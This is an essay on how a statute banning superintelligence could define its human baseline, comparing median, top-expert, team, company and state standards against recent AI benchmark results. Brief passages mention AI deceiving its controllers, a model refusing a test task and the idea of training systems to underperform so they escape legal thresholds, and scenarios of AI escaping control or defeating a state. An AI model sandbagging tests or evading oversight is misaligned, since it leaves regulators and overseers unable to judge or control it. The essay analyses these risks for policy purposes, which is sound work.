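Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the case for saying yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. They argued that AI has reached human-level intelligence "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They sort the evidence into three tiers, as summarised by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have met the first two, and that general intelligence does not require the third, since few humans achieve it either.

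Todd reached the opposite conclusion in the same season by looking at what the systems could not do. The systems were worse than almost all humans at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at dealing with people who were trying to cheat them. They often failed at simple web navigation and could not beat children at Pokémon. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether failures at everyday tasks should count against AI, and less about what it could do. A person who wins olympiad medals but cannot organise a decorator is still generally intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues. Todd's view fits better with a statute that requires AI to match people across nearly all tasks, because the failures would then count.

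Some of the failures disappeared within months. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, requires a system to work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. OpenAI's next major model, released on 3 September, scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 96% of the levels more efficiently than the test's human baseline, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation told OpenAI.

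At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman believes the company has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman tied the new era to computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. That is much narrower than outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI launched Astra without results from one of its own benchmarks of economic work. Those results would have been the most relevant evidence for the charter's definition.

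Brockman's opinion would not bind a court, but a prosecutor would certainly quote it. A ban on AI that matches the median adult at most cognitive tasks would very probably cover Astra and its main rivals, all of which are on sale. If the ban instead used skilled adults as the reference population, or covered only AI that matches the median adult at nearly all tasks, the developers would have a real defence based on the tasks their systems still fail, though the number of such tasks is shrinking.

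### A ban on AGI under another name

Opponents of a median baseline can therefore object that it bans AGI under the name of superintelligence. The wording supports them, because S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary define superintelligence with the phrase "match or exceed", which Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI. Their paper defines superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, as AI that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains. On the scale from Morris and colleagues, median performance among skilled adults is level 2 and superintelligence is level 5.

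Morris and colleagues also expect different dangers at different levels. They think the risks below level 3 come mostly from people misusing AI. Mass job losses become likely at level 3, in their view, and most fears about human extinction concern levels 4 and 5, where a system might deceive the people who are supposed to control it. If they are right, a median baseline takes effect well before the danger that a superintelligence ban is meant to prevent, and the public loses any benefits from the intermediate systems.

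A legislature that wanted to leave AGI legal could still use the median to set how far a superintelligence must exceed the best humans. Todd reports that AI Futures, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional. This quantifies "greatly", but it requires a test with no maximum score. If the median professional in each field completes 60 of 100 tasks and the best specialists complete 80, the gap is 20, and a superintelligence would have to complete 120, more than the test contains.

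Some supporters of a ban would reply that AGI is the right place to stop. Sanders wants an immediate pause on advanced AI development as well as a permanent ban on superintelligence, so he already means to halt work well before superintelligence. These supporters reason that AI able to do nearly everything people do could also do AI research. Todd suggests that this might compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI which runs the whole research process without human input could lead to superintelligence. Developers have begun to move in that direction, and OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. If AGI can build superintelligence faster than a legislature can react, a law that applies only to superintelligence will fail.

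The danger this argument describes is real, but comparing AI with the median adult is a poor way to detect it. Both Todd and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI might automate AI research before it can do everything else people do. Such a system could fall below the median at remembering stories or judging music, so a ban based on median performance at nearly all tasks would not cover it. Comparing the system with the median adult at AI research would not help either, because the median adult cannot do AI research. The useful comparison is with the researchers the system would replace.

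## Is the best human expert a better baseline?

A top-expert baseline fits the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" better than a median one, and it would leave AGI legal if systems had to exceed it by a margin to count as superintelligent. But it is much harder to measure, and a system could become dangerous well before meeting it. How high the baseline is depends on what a law means by "better than all humans".

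### Three meanings of "better than all humans"

The phrase could mean better than each person overall. In the earlier example, the most gifted human completes 45 of the 100 tasks, so a system that completes 46 outscores every person. Sanders's phrase "smarter than any human" most naturally means this, which is a lower standard than it sounds. The system that completed 70 tasks easily meets it, although specialists still beat that system at many tasks. Real systems arguably meet it too, since no one person can write software, translate dozens of languages and solve Olympiad problems as well as they can. Their developers would point to the everyday tasks that the systems still fail, and the outcome would depend on how the court weighted the tasks.

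A stricter law would require a system to beat the best specialist in every field, including the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best radiologist at reading scans. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses this standard when it describes superintelligence as "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". A system that lost to even one specialist would not meet this definition. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of beating the best specialist in each of 50 fields, and the results are independent. Its chance of beating all 50 is 61%. If its chance in each field is 90%, its chance of beating all 50 falls to about 1 in 200.

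The phrase could also mean better than the best performance ever recorded. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* interprets Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition this way, as requiring a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. In theory this is the strictest reading, because the best performance in history is at least as good as the best by anyone now living. But few kinds of work have records. Nobody knows which contract was the best ever drafted, and Sun Tzu left a book but no test score to compare against. In chess, which does have records, computers passed the best humans decades ago. A system may also have learned a famous performance from its training data. Examiners can give a living specialist a new task in any field, so in practice the strictest requirement is to beat the best living specialist in every field.

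### The best of how many?

Examiners can't test every specialist, so they have to use the best person in a sample. In a small sample, that person is usually far below the best in the world.

If ability follows a bell curve, the shortfall can be calculated in standard deviations, a measure of spread. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Someone with score *x* is the best of *n* people if the other *n* − 1 all score lower. The chance of that is Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1), where Φ(*x*) is the share of the population scoring below *x*. Averaging over all possible scores gives the expected best score, *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*, where φ is the height of the bell curve.

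| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 24 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

On an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 24 people would score about 129 and the best of eight billion about 196.

The bell curve is unreliable at such extremes, as human height shows. If men average 1.76 metres with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, a bell curve puts the tallest of four billion men at about 2.2 metres. Robert Wadlow reached 2.72 metres because an overactive pituitary gland kept him growing. Rare causes that barely affect the middle of a distribution can produce its most extreme members, and this may be true of exceptional ability too. Test designers also often convert people's ranks into scores that fit a bell curve, so the shape of the scores is partly a convention.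 So 1.95 for 24 people is a fair estimate for many abilities, but 6.4 is only an illustration.

A simpler argument does not depend on a bell curve. If 25 people are chosen at random and there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one chosen has a 1 in 25 chance of beating the other 24. So on average, 4% of the population can beat the best of 24 randomly chosen people, which is 320 million people out of eight billion.

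### Claude Opus 5.5 against 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with experts in AI research on eight tasks, such as training language models and choosing their training data. It measured how well each contestant designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Contestants described their experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip and last up to 120 hours.

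The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline. It was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Its advantage in the quality of the final result was much smaller, with an average score of 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1. Each attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. Two other leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also measured as more efficient than the baseline, but their confidence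 intervals were wide enough that the experts might have been more efficient.

These results are weak evidence about the best expert alive. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so each baseline was the best result from about three people. By the argument above, we should expect one in four people from the same pool to beat the best of three. If 10,000 people in the world could have attempted a task and the three were chosen at random, that would be about 2,500 people. The experts were not chosen at random. Judging by where they worked, they seem to have been well above average for the field, though the very best researchers may have had little reason to take part. Opus 5.5 also beat the human baseline by a clear margin, so some people who could beat the baseline would still lose to the model, but the study can't show how many.

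The 2.3 is also an average. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's efficiency often varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a system can beat the experts on average and still lose to them at particular tasks. Those losses would count under a law that required it to win in every field. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn reasonably treated as missing data. A court could not do the same, because a developer might train a system to refuse a few tasks and then argue that it fell short of the best humans.

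Models might soon overtake the best expert, even if that expert is far better than the recruited ones. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model would overtake a researcher ten times as efficient as the human baseline about six months after Opus 5.5. The quality of final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of expert.

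TasteVal does not measure the separate skill of choosing which research is worth doing. Anthropic has published a test of that skill with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those answers about 77% of the time. But such a test could not identify a system with better judgment than the experts, because the system would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

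### A contest with the whole field present

The International Mathematical Olympiad has no such sampling problem, because every contestant attempts the same problems and the best scores are public. In July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants in Shanghai got full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems also got full marks. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had a limited time to submit answers. Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human help and that the Olympiad's organisers graded its system's solutions.

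Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 points out of 42 in 2025. That was enough for a gold medal, but five human contestants got full marks. AI systems therefore fell short of a top-expert baseline in 2025 and met it a year later.

The 2026 systems did not exceed the baseline, and no later system can exceed it on those problems, because nobody can score more than 42. A ban on systems that "exceed" the best humans would need a harder test or a different measure, such as time. The Olympiad is also open only to contestants under 20, so it identifies the best young competitors at a particular kind of problem, not the best mathematicians in the world.

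### Turning "vastly" into a number

Most definitions of superintelligence require a system to beat the best humans by a wide margin, using words such as "significantly" or "vastly". "Significantly" is risky in a statute because statisticians call a difference significant when chance is unlikely to explain it, even if the difference is tiny. Opus 5.5's average of 1.14 in TasteVal had a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.31, so the model was significantly better than the human baseline in that sense, although few people would call it vastly better.

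The AI Futures Project has tried to define the margin precisely, as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The main text of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says "2x greater", which some readers would take to mean three times as large, but the notes give a formula for AI researchers that settles the question:

(s_AI − s_top) = 2 × (s_top − s_median)

Here *s* is ability in standard deviations above the median, so the median is zero and the formula reduces to s_AI = 3 × s_top. This means the system must be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

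To place a system on this scale, the AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of people produced by the same process as the real ones, for example on "parallel Earths". It then converts the share of these people that the system outperforms to standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the best researcher at a company is 3 standard deviations above the median, which about 1 person in 740 reaches. A superintelligent researcher would have to be 9 above the median. About one person in nine billion billion would reach that level, and it would take more than a billion Earths to hold that many people. This assumption is workable in a forecasting model, but no examiner could observe such a rank, and the calculation relies on the far tail of the bell curve, where it is least trustworthy.

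The formula also triples any error in the best human's score. If examiners treated the best of 24 randomly chosen people as the best human, they would set the threshold at 3 × 1.95, or about 5.8 standard deviations. The expected score for the best of eight billion people is 6.4 standard deviations. A law could then classify a system as superintelligent even though a living person was better.

The other end of the gap is also hypothetical. For general superintelligence, the "median professional" is the median of an imagined profession made up of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, and then trained for the task. The AI Futures Project chose this so that the threshold would not depend on how large or capable each real profession was. The correction is sensible, but no court could test such a group.

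The group's earlier definition shows how much the unit matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the top researcher's lead over the median one, and required a superintelligent AI researcher to lead the top researcher by "2 doublings more". They explained this as a difference "2x greater in log space", which measures the lead in doublings rather than absolute amounts. The two phrases usually give different answers. Suppose the median researcher produces 10 useful results a year and the best produces 20, which is one doubling.

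| Interpretation of the margin | Results a year needed |
|---|---|
| Twice the gap, in results | 40 |
| Twice the gap, in doublings | 80 |
| Two doublings more than the gap | 160 |

The last two match only if the best researcher produces four times as much as the median one. A system that produced 100 results a year would be superintelligent under one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's phrases but not the other. In a criminal trial, the defendant's freedom could depend on which phrase the court followed.

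A legislature has simpler options, such as counting head-to-head wins. A law could require, for example, that expert judges prefer the system's work to the best specialist's in 95 of 100 cases, without knowing which is which. That would suit contracts and research plans, which have no maximum score, as long as the judges can recognise work better than their own. It would suit games less well. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that chess ratings must level off, because once play is nearly perfect nobody can get far ahead. The percentile scale used by Morris and colleagues is not an option, because it stops at 100% and so can't distinguish a system slightly better than the best human from one a thousand times better.

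The margin could also be a saving in time or resources, such as reaching the best specialist's result with a tenth of the computing. TasteVal's efficiency measure works this way, and it can distinguish between two contestants who both get full marks. However, a developer could evade the threshold by running a system on fewer chips to slow it down. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the hardware for the test, or base the test on what the system could do with all the hardware its developer owns.

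A definition can replace other vague words with numbers in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is less demanding than a best-specialist standard, but it specifies the level of skill, the share of tasks and the date, which none of the proposed bans does.

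### Does a top-expert baseline spare AGI?

The main argument for the top-expert baseline is that it matches what people mean by superintelligence. A defendant whose system beat the best living specialist in every field could hardly argue that it wasn't superintelligent in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition would also exclude AI that does most ordinary jobs well, including the systems now on sale, which still fail at some tasks most adults can do.

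A best-expert baseline leaves AGI legal only if the law includes a margin. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. According to the essay, no single human has that kind of intelligence, only a large collection of top experts. The AI Futures Project likewise treats matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a separate milestone, below superintelligence. A ban on AI that can "match or exceed" the best experts would cover both. Supporters who want to keep such AGI legal therefore need one of the margins above, despite the problems of measuring it.

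Proof would be difficult even without a margin. A prosecutor would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that no living specialist was better than the system, and the defence could always suggest someone whom nobody had tested. Sampling can't remove that doubt. If a system beats 24 randomly chosen specialists, examiners can be 95% confident only that fewer than 12% of specialists are better than it. To bring that figure below 1%, the system would have to beat 299 specialists in a row, and examiners would have to repeat the test in every field. A drafter could avoid this problem by making the sample the standard, for instance "better than each of 50 specialists drawn at random from a published register". A court could apply that standard, although it would no longer refer to the best human.

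### Dangerous before it is best at everything

The more serious objection is that a system could be dangerous while still losing to specialists in a few fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast describes how this could happen in AI research. If AI could do all the coding of a top AI company's best engineer by March 2027, their median dates were November 2027 for an AI vastly better than the best human researchers and April 2028 for one vastly better than the best humans at everything. During those five months, the superhuman researcher would speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 250 or more, but a ban on AI that outperforms humans in every field would not yet apply. In the group's later model, progress is slower, but AI still becomes superhuman at AI research before it becomes superintelligent in general.

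TasteVal makes this objection more pressing, because designing AI experiments is one of the skills that climb depends on. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks were small and easy to score, and none of the submissions they classified contained a wholly new idea. Even so, a ban that applied only once AI also beat the best poets and tax lawyers would leave out of account the evidence from the field where early warning matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also singles out automated AI research as something that could bring superintelligence sooner than expected.

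A legislature could keep the top-expert baseline but apply it to each dangerous field separately. A system would then be covered if it far surpassed the best specialists at AI research, or at breaking into computers, even if it did badly at everything else. The list of fields would have to be short, because even a chess program far surpasses the best human at chess. Such a ban might also apply very soon. If the legal standard were being twice as efficient as the experts sampled in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 would already meet it on its average result, although the confidence interval would give its developer a good defence.

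Comparing AI with one specialist at a time also leaves out the advantage of being able to run many copies at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "superhuman AI researcher" is only as skilled as the best human researcher, but it works 30 times as fast, and its developer can run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs. A company with 100 researchers could therefore run 3,000 copies, which together could do as much work as 90,000 researchers of that skill. Under a legal test that measured only the quality of each copy's work, the AI would count as equal to the best human researcher.

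## Should the baseline be a team, a company or a state?

Groups do most hard intellectual work. No engineer could design a modern airliner alone, and no lawyer working alone could finish the paperwork for a large merger before the deadline. A law that compares AI with individuals, even the best ones, uses a standard below what people already achieve together. In the earlier example, the system that completed 90 tasks beat the best specialists but lost to the firm with a thousand staff. A collective baseline takes the firm into account, but it is harder to specify because a drafter has to decide who belongs to the group, how long it has to work, and how to combine its members' answers into one result.

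### Are companies already superintelligent?

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from the online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces the definition of this third form, which requires the system's performance across many general fields to vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". Companies are current cognitive systems, so no existing company can qualify. The baseline is therefore collective, because a new system has to beat the best existing organisation and not just the best person.

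Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that corporations are already artificial, intelligent agents that share the planet with individual humans. If an ordinary large company were also superintelligent, a superintelligent machine might be no more capable than the firms that governments have regulated for centuries, and a ban on superintelligence would be hard to justify.

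In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that companies fall short of superintelligence mainly because a group outperforms its members only at work they can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

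Yudkowsky also argues that companies make mistakes that outsiders can predict. He calls an agent "efficient" if nobody can predict which way its estimates will be wrong or think of a better strategy than the one it follows (Arbital, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*). Companies fail this test whenever their share price falls after an obviously bad decision. Companies also think no faster than their staff, and they can't redesign the human brains that do most of their thinking.

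These are good reasons to deny that companies are superintelligent. They don't show that a machine as capable as a company would be safe, because a machine need not share a company's weaknesses. The most useful point for a drafter is that a company's advantage over individuals varies by task. A company is far better than any individual at designing aircraft, but only about as good as its best employee at Go. A statute that used "a large company" as its baseline would therefore require a superintelligence to outperform individuals by a different margin on each task.

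The time limit makes the baseline even more uneven. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could. Target's advantage is in the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months to design. A test would therefore measure the organisation if it allowed a year, but little more than the individual staff if it allowed an hour.

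A bigger group doesn't reliably do better, either. One commenter on those notes compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one said that graphene experiments had gone from simple to extremely difficult within a few years. Lists of famous discoveries are a crude measure, since people may remember only so many per generation. But under either explanation, a drafter couldn't assume that ten times as many people make the baseline ten times as high.

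### A company's output as the threshold

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses a company as a yardstick. It says that within ten years AI might outperform specialists in most fields and match the "productive activity" of "one of today's largest corporations". This is a forecast, not a legal definition. But it also proposes an international body to inspect projects above some capability threshold, and the comparison with a corporation is the closest it comes to describing where superintelligence might begin.

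The sentence uses individual experts as the baseline for the quality of the work and a company as the baseline for the quantity. Combining the two is sensible because a machine that equals one expert poses very different problems from a machine that does the work of 100,000 experts. The word "today's" also ties the baseline to a date, which most of the definitions in the proposed bans lack.

A court would struggle to apply "productive activity", though. In 2023 Walmart had about two million employees, most of them in shops and warehouses, while Apple was worth several times as much and had fewer than a tenth as many staff. If the court counted hours of work, Walmart would set the threshold, but much of that work is physical. If it counted revenue, it would measure customers' demand as well as the company's abilities. An AI system's output also depends on how many chips its developer rents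 and how much work people give it, so a developer could keep a very capable system below the threshold by not selling it.

The company baseline also may not reliably indicate danger. Yudkowsky points out that rival firms, governments and trading partners constrain companies, and that executives can go to prison. Employees can refuse an order or report it to the police. An AI system with the same output as Apple would have no employees to refuse, and the threat of prison would not deter it. It could therefore be much more dangerous than Apple, although it would still face every other company and government.

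### Teams against machines

Direct comparisons between AI and groups of people exist only on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists, formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

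The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems. Together, the teams solved about 35%, or eight problems, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. Those eight included all five that o4-mini solved.

The contest probably understated what teams of mathematicians can do. None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced subjects. A team that tried every problem in turn would have had 12 minutes for each, whereas participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. But Epoch AI helped the teams by choosing problems to suit the participants' knowledge. The difference between 19% and 22% is less than one problem, and Epoch AI treated the two scores as roughly equal.

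Models have since far exceeded these scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The MIT teams attempted only the three easier tiers. Nobody has repeated the contest with Astra, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would almost certainly beat the teams' combined 35% on easier ones.

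Programming gives a cleaner comparison, because its top university contest is for teams. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). No human team solved the remaining problem, so even all the human teams combined would have lost. The students were among the best programmers their age, but a software company could have assembled a stronger team.

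In forecasting, the result depends on whether individuals or teams compete. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows an AI system leading the summer cup on 20 August 2026, with people in second and third place. When the cup ended, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But many entrants are amateurs, so winning a cup does not mean beating the best forecasters.

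Metaculus also compares AI with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points a question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. This was effectively a tie, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate set of questions.

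However, four of the ten professionals beat every bot when they were ranked individually. In Wilson's comparison, AI is therefore below a top-expert baseline, while a team of bots is level with a team of experts. A collective baseline is no more demanding than an individual one if the AI systems may also form a team, although it usually sounds more demanding.

### Combining a group's answers

The FrontierMath contest gave the humans several different scores, and the model beat only one of them.

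| Rule for scoring the humans | Their score | Did o4-mini (22%) beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight teams | 19% | yes, by less than one problem |
| Best team | 26% | no |
| Any team correct | 35% | no |

The last rule, pooling, can greatly raise a group's score if the members succeed on different problems. Suppose eight teams each have a 0.2 chance of solving a given problem, and their results are independent. All eight fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.83. Over 23 problems, the pooled score would be about 19.

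The eight MIT teams averaged about 19% on the 23 problems, and together they solved only eight. They gave about 35 correct answers in total, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight problems. We would expect this if some problems were within reach and the rest were too hard for everyone. If every team had a 55% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance at the other 15, the average team would score 19% and the pooled score would be 35%, just as in the contest. A ninth team of the same kind would have added almost nothing.

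A court therefore can't work out a group's baseline from its members' individual scores. If it assumed the members' results were independent, it would expect the eight teams to solve 19 problems when they solved only eight. A system that solved 15 would then seem to fall short of the baseline, even though it had solved nearly twice as many problems as the teams.

Pooling also favors the humans in two ways. It gives them eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It also assumes that someone can tell which of the eight answers is right. That is easy if a computer can check the answer, but not if eight teams have drafted different contracts.

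Real groups combine their opinions by other methods. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists averaging, markets, and choosing the claim the group finds most credible, as quiz teams do. Different methods can give opposite results. If seven teams make the same mistake and the eighth is right, the group is right under pooling and wrong under a majority vote. In a discussion, the result depends on whether the eighth team can persuade the others.

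A team's membership matters as much as its method. Wilson found that a team of the ten best bots tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12.08 points a question. Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts and compares the logarithms of the probabilities. If the professionals gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, a 12-point gap would mean that the bots gave it about 44%. The weaker bots made the median less accurate, and weaker people could do the same to a human team.

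A statute could avoid most of these problems by requiring the group to submit a single answer and letting its members decide how to reach it. Teams in the ICPC programming contest work this way, as do companies that bid for contracts. The statute would still have to specify who is in the group and how long they have to answer.

### Thousands of copies of one expert

A developer might be able to run thousands of copies of one model, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, where 3,000 copies each work 30 times as fast as a person. One objection to any team or company baseline is therefore that many copies of an expert-level system already amount to an organisation, so a law that applies only once a single copy outperforms a company will apply far too late. Yudkowsky's essay strengthens the objection by arguing that a growing company has to hire people who often misunderstand each other and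 want different things, while an AI could add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

The objection is right about work that people can divide. If 1,000 lawyers can review 100,000 contracts in a week and one copy of a model can review 3,000, then 34 copies can review more than the lawyers can. Speed also gives the copies an advantage on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Hiring more people doesn't speed up these tasks, but a system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person can finish a month's reasoning in a day.

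For problems that need a new idea, copies may add much less, because they tend to fail on the same problems. In Epoch AI's preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five contest problems as o4-mini, so pooling the two models would have gained nothing. Different companies built those models, and copies of a single model should be even more alike. So 3,000 copies of a competent physicist would not match an Einstein, for the same reason that ten thousand average physicists would not. Extra copies still have some value, because running a model again sometimes produces a different answer.

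So the objection is no reason to abandon a collective baseline. It does show that the law must compare a group of people with all the copies the developer could run, whether the ban regulates each model or a group of models. If the law counted only the copies running on the day of the test, the developer could avoid the ban by switching most of them off.

### A state as the baseline

The British bill takes the collective approach further by testing whether a system could overcome the armed forces, Government, intelligence services and police. This tracks loss of control more closely than any comparison with a team or company, because these are the people who would have to stop a system that escaped its developer. The test also avoids several of the problems above. It needs no list of tasks, and no rule for combining answers, because the authorities would cooperate as they do in reality. It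 includes copies automatically, since a system attacking a government would use as many as it could run. No AI system on sale has yet overpowered a government, so the test is much less likely than a median-human baseline to outlaw products in daily use.

If the baseline is a state, the threshold depends on how strong that state is. Iceland has no standing army, and a system that could overwhelm its authorities might not be able to overwhelm those of the United States. The same software could therefore count as a superintelligence under Icelandic law but not under American law. A country that neglected its cyberdefences would also lower its own threshold, even if its law stayed the same. A lower threshold for weaker states makes some sense, because they need protection from weaker systems. But software crosses borders, so an American developer could lawfully build something that Iceland had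 no means of stopping.

A state can also be vulnerable to things that are not intelligent. In 2017 the NotPetya worm, a self-spreading program that used no AI, disabled computers in Ukrainian ministries, banks and power companies. A narrow AI system that wrote better worms might therefore meet a state-level test without surpassing people at anything else. That suits a law against dangerous AI, but the word "superintelligence" fits such a system poorly, as a defendant would argue.

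It would also be hard to prove that a system could defeat a state, because nobody can stage a real attack on the police and intelligence services to see whether the system would win. Officials could run exercises with serving officers defending a copy of a government network, but these would reveal little about whether the system could deceive ministers or turn one agency against another. The outcome of a real attack would also depend on defences that governments keep secret. A court could hear evidence about those defences in private, but the developer would have had to decide whether to start the project without seeing it.

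A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by describing a standard set of defences, such as a security team of a given size with specified equipment and a week's warning, and asking whether a system could defeat them. Developers could then test their systems in advance. But the standard team would have to resemble the real authorities closely, or the law would lose its main advantage over an ordinary team baseline. In an international agreement, governments would also have to decide whose defences to copy. Copying the strongest state's would leave weaker states exposed to systems below the threshold, while copying the weakest state's might cover systems that most countries could easily control.

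## Should the baseline be humanity as a whole?

A ban could avoid choosing between strong and weak states by comparing AI with all of humanity. People who favour this baseline often conflate AI that outperforms humanity's combined intellectual output with AI that could defeat humanity in a conflict.

A system could outperform humanity without being able to defeat it, and the reverse is also possible. A system that produced more good science, law and engineering in a year than everyone alive would outperform humanity, but it could not defeat humanity if it ran in three data centres whose staff could cut the power. Another system might be mediocre at nearly everything, yet able to design a virus deadly enough to kill everyone and trick a laboratory into making it. That system could defeat humanity even though its intellectual output would be tiny.

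### Who uses which idea

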